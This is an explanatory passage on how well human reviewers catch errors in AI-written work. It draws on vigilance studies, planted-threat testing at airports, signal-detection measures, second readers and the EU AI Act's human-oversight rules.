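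Most of the evidence on monitoring comes from dials, radar screens and cockpits. Mackworth's participants knew what a double jump looked like, but someone who reviews a report written by an AI system has no fixed signal to look for. The report might contain an invented figure, a conclusion that doesn't follow or a source that doesn't support the claim. It might also omit an important fact, leaving nothing on the page for the reviewer to notice.

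Sensitivity (d′) and criterion are hard to calculate for someone reviewing machine-written text, because both require agreement about which items contain a signal. Detection rates from vigilance experiments therefore can't predict how many errors the reviewer will miss. Errors may also be harder to notice in well-written text than on a dial, because a fluent report reads coherently even when parts of it are wrong.

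The pace of work also differs. A report stays on the screen, like a mammogram, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can reread the paragraph. A daily quota removes much of this advantage, so the size of the queue probably matters more here than Mackworth's half-hour limit.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, may bring the older problem back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents during the work, because reviewing finished outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors and some of their actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Such supervision could prevent harm that a later review would only discover. But it would also put the supervisor in much the same position as a radar operator, watching for rare, brief signals at the machine's pace.

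The reviewer may also be worse at the task than the machine. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the person checking it has no good basis for overruling it, and "has been given an impossible task". Bainbridge thought this person could judge only whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable. For closer checking, the computer would have to use methods and a speed that people can follow, even if other methods were more efficient. However, some work is easier to check than to do. For example, a reviewer who could not have written a program may still be able to test it.

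When checking is hard, a reviewer can make the results worse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. It also describes a model by Zhong that helps explain how this can happen. In the model, each person or machine in a chain of decisions may correct an existing error or introduce a new one, and the key quantity is the ratio of the two probabilities.

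Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an AI's errors but also changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| AI's errors | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Review nearly halves the errors of the weakest AI, makes no difference when the AI's error rate is about 3%, and more than doubles the errors of the strongest AI. Reviewing the strongest AI could still be worthwhile if the six errors the reviewer corrects are much more serious than the twenty the reviewer introduces.

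## How can a review team find out which of the three is short, and what helps?

A team can mix known errors into the ordinary work and measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce. If it repeats the measurement under different conditions, it can find out whether the reviewers are short of time and attention, skill, or rest.

### A test with planted errors

The team needs test items with known answers. Some should contain one error each, preferably of a kind the machine has made before, and the rest should be sound. At least two specialists should agree on every answer, because an unnoticed error in a supposedly sound item would make a reviewer who caught it look over-cautious. The organisers then divide the items into three sets of similar difficulty. Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not which items are tests.

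Each reviewer handles one set when rested and unhurried, another early in a shift with the normal queue, and another late in such a shift. The sets should rotate, so that some reviewers get a set when rested and others get the same set late in a shift. Otherwise the effect of a harder set could be mistaken for the effect of fatigue.

Suppose the reviewers catch 92% of the planted errors when rested and unhurried, 80% under normal load and 71% late in the shift. The 8% they miss under the best conditions comes from a lack of skill or from the difficulty of the task. Normal load lowers the catch rate by 12 points, and fatigue lowers it by another 9.

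The team can give the same items to its best specialists to see how much of the 8 points training could recover. If the specialists catch 97%, about 5 points probably reflect skill that the other reviewers could learn. The remaining 3 may be errors that nobody can find from the material provided, such as an invented figure with no source to check it against. Reviewers would then need better sources, and more training would do little.

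The split between load and fatigue is less certain, because it depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the team adds a fourth condition, in which reviewers work late in the shift but without time pressure, and they catch 90%.

| | Unhurried | Normal load |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, early in the shift | 92% | 80% |
| Late in the shift | 90% | 71% |

Adding load first and fatigue second gives the original split of 12 points to load and 9 to fatigue. Adding fatigue first gives 2 points to fatigue and 19 to load. Both orders total 21 points, and neither is more correct. The split changes because the two variables interact: a late hour lowers the rate by 2 points without a queue and by 9 with one. If the fourth rate had been 83%, the two effects would add up and the order wouldn't matter.

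A manager can avoid the problem by asking how much each remedy would improve the team's current performance. Late in the shift, removing the load would raise detection from 71% to 90%, while replacing the tired reviewers with rested ones would raise it only to 80%. These gains of 19 and 9 points add up to more than the 21-point total, so they are not shares of it, but they indicate which remedy to try first.

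The test also needs many planted errors. With 100 in each condition, the 95% interval for the 9-point drop runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of 21. With 400, it runs from a fall of 3 points to a fall of 15. The interval is somewhat wider if some reviewers or errors are very different from the rest. If 3% of items contain a planted error, 400 errors require more than 13,000 items, which would take ten reviewers handling 20 items an hour about 67 hours each. They would do most of that work anyway, but the unhurried condition takes extra staff time.

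### False alarms and the share of errors

The team has to record how often reviewers object to sound items, because detection can drop when reviewers become more reluctant to object. Suppose the rested reviewers in the example wrongly flag 5% of sound items, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3.05. If they still flag 5% under normal load, d′ has fallen to 2.49, and they have become worse at telling errors from sound work. If false alarms drop to about 1.4%, d′ has not changed, and they are only demanding more evidence before they object. Without the false-alarm rate, a manager could spend money on training people who can already recognise the errors.

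Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 5 items in 1,000 contain a real error and the team plants 30 more, reviewers meet seven times as many errors. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the test will probably overstate how many errors the same reviewers would catch in ordinary work.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional baggage screeners each took an hour-long test twice. Half the bags contained a threat in one session and an eighth in the other. Hit and false alarm rates were both higher when threats were common, which suggests that screeners used a more lenient criterion. The experimenters had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the gap in false alarms between the two sessions still widened from the first 20 minutes to the next 20. Screeners apparently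 had to experience the threat rate before they fully adjusted to it.

A review team should plant the same share of errors in every condition and let reviewers get used to that share before the count starts. The absolute rates may still be too high, but the comparison between conditions will be fairer.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have run a test of this kind for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. The screener then examines the bag again without the planted image, in case it hid a real threat. A review team would likewise have to remove every planted error before releasing the work.

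The European Commission's 2015 regulation forbids any sign that a planted image is coming. It requires a message after a hit, after a miss and after an alarm on a bag with no planted image. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. An earlier regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008), called for a minimum and a maximum share of planted images, and for new images to be added regularly so that screeners don't memorize them. The minimum and maximum are secret because they could help smugglers.

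Do the scores mean anything? Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how reliable the scores were, meaning what share of the variation between screeners reflected lasting differences and not luck in which images each one happened to get. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average screener detected less than 90% of them. Reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

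r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original score and r₂ that of a score based on k times as many images. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining. If a manager ranks reviewers on 20 planted errors each, the ranking will mostly reflect chance.

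The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 cases analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% better odds of finding the real item. Scores on planted images are therefore relevant to real detection, but the planted images were easier to detect than the real items, so a screener who scores 90% on them may find fewer than 90% of real items.

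Part of the reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 planted images from an airport. In about one in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to everything around it, and screeners detected these threats more easily. The effect on the overall score was small. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without such images. A team that plants errors in written work could easily distort its score more, for example by inserting a false sentence in a style the machine never uses.

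Two weaknesses of the airport system are more serious for anyone who copies it. It could not provide a false-alarm rate, because it counted only the total number of rejected bags, many of which contained large bottles of liquid or other banned items. Average scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images. They also warn that a screener who meets threats only as planted images may relax when the system reports that a bag contains no planted image, and overlook a real threat in it. A reviewer who objects to a paragraph and learns that nobody planted an error there could overlook a real error in the same way.

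Planted images have also helped to separate the effects of load and time on task. In a 2016 study of airport data, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found that over sessions of up to 30 minutes, detection stayed stable when screeners examined few images a minute but fell from 94% to 87% when they examined more than 5.4 a minute. This is a real case of the interaction in the worked example.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour. But both studies measured load by how fast the screeners worked. A screener who chose to hurry would count as having a high load, so impatience rather than the queue might have caused the misses. In the 2023 study, lasting differences between screeners explained more of the variation in detection (9.9%) than time on task, load, date and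 time of day combined (1.8%).

### Remedies for too little time

When detection falls mainly when workload is high, the obvious remedy is to add staff or limit each person's caseload. The two trials of shorter hospital shifts support this only indirectly, because neither randomised caseload.

Self-pacing costs less and seemed to work for the English mammogram readers, though a daily quota would remove much of the benefit. In the 2023 airport study, screeners who could stop whenever they felt tired worked for 35 minutes on average and said that about half an hour was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes instead of the current EU limit of 20.

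Extra time is wasted on reviewers who don't know what an error looks like, or who stop early by choice.

### Remedies for too little skill

Training should help most when rested, unhurried reviewers still miss errors that specialists catch. Planted errors can give reviewers the quick feedback that ordinary review lacks, and may also keep them interested.

Feedback can also shift a reviewer's criterion for flagging errors. A reviewer who has just learned of three misses may start flagging everything doubtful, which raises both hits and false alarms without any gain in skill. This helps if misses do much more harm than false alarms. But a manager could mistake the change for learning, and it may fade when the planted errors stop.

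The usual proposal for maintaining skills is regular practice without the machine. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, argues that people can oversee an AI system only if they keep doing some of its work themselves, and that employers should require this instead of relying on good intentions. Unused skills do fade, but the article cites no trial in which such practice kept reviewers good at catching a machine's errors, and nobody knows how much practice would be enough. A team could test this by giving half its reviewers a day a month without the machine and comparing how many planted errors each half catches after six months.

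Training is a poor remedy for load or fatigue. In the worked example, a perfect course might recover about 5 of the 29 points that reviewers lose by the end of the shift. Training also does not reliably prevent automation bias.

### Remedies for fatigue

A drop in detection late in the shift could come from time on task, the time of day or lack of sleep. A break helps mainly with time on task, so the team can test reviewers again just after a 20-minute break. If detection recovers, more breaks may be enough. If it stays low, the reviewers probably need more sleep or different hours.

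The evidence for frequent breaks is weaker than the rules about them suggest. In an hour-long experiment that Buser describes, some screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work and others worked straight through. The two groups' detection did not clearly differ, and neither group got worse during the hour. The screeners without breaks reported more distress, which could matter over months. Among mammogram readers, breaks brought back some false alarms. The evidence for breaks is stronger in jobs with brief signals.

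Rest rules are the remedy for sleep loss. They should not rely on reviewers to report their own fatigue, because people judge it badly after a week of short nights. Shorter shifts also need extra staff, or reviewers will be less tired but have a heavier workload.

### A second reader

A second reader seems to help whatever the cause. If two people each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In practice they tend to miss the same errors, so the share that gets past both is usually higher.

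Suppose a batch contains 1,000 errors, and 100 of them are of a kind that neither reader has learned to recognise. Each reader also misses 100 of the other 900, independently. Each still misses 200 in total, or 20%. Together they miss the 100 that neither can recognise and about 11 of the rest, which makes 11%, nearly three times what independence implies. In general, for two readers with the same miss rate m:

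chance that both miss = m² + r m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses, about 0.44 in this example. If r is 1, the second reader adds nothing.

A second reader helps most with misses caused by fatigue or interruptions, because these usually affect people at different times, though two readers on the same night shift may both be tired. Readers are more likely to miss the same errors when they share training or instructions, or when the errors are hard for anyone to spot. The two Aloha inspectors who missed the same cracks, for example, may have shared a weakness, since inspectors there had much the same brief training. A colleague from another department, or one who works from the original sources instead of the machine's summary, would probably add more than a second reader with the same background.

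Double reading also uses twice as many reviewer hours. A team that introduces it without hiring anyone halves the time available for each reading, which could make things worse if load was the problem. The second reader should not see the first one's verdict, since people tend to follow advice that is usually right. To find out whether double reading is worth the extra hours, the team can give both readers the same planted errors and count how many both miss.

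### Separate rules for the three

Industries with a long history of accidents regulate skill, staffing and hours separately. The first two rows of the table list some of the main US requirements for airline pilots and nuclear control-room operators. The last row lists the EU AI Act's requirements for people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

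| | Competence | Availability | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots | Licence; captains normally take a check or simulator training every six months | At least two pilots | Duty limit of 9 to 14 hours for a two-pilot crew, depending on start time and number of flights; 10 hours' rest beforehand |
| US nuclear operators | Six-year licence; operating test every year | At least two senior operators and two operators per shift at a plant with one running reactor | At most 16 hours' work in any 24 and 72 in any seven days; normally 10 hours off between shifts |
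| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Necessary competence" and "training" | "Necessary support", undefined | Nothing specific |

The US rules don't let an employer trade one requirement against another, so a nuclear plant can't use good test results to justify an exhausted crew. But the limits are compromises, and work that stays within them can still be unsafe. An operator who works 16 hours has probably been awake for at least 17, which is long enough to impair performance measurably. Minimum staffing rules also don't limit how many alarms each person has to deal with.

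Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

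Neither article mentions workload, caseload, fatigue, breaks or working hours. "Support" could include enough colleagues and enough time, but the Act doesn't define it, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. General EU law limits most employees to an average of 48 hours a week and gives them 11 hours' rest a day, but those limits are the same whether someone checks 20 decisions a day or 400. An organisation could therefore appoint a well-trained reviewer with full authority to overrule the machine, allow them a minute per case, and argue that it had complied.

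Article 14 does require a second reader in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until "at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. The Act does not require the two people to have different training or use different evidence, so they may have the same weaknesses.

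These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws.
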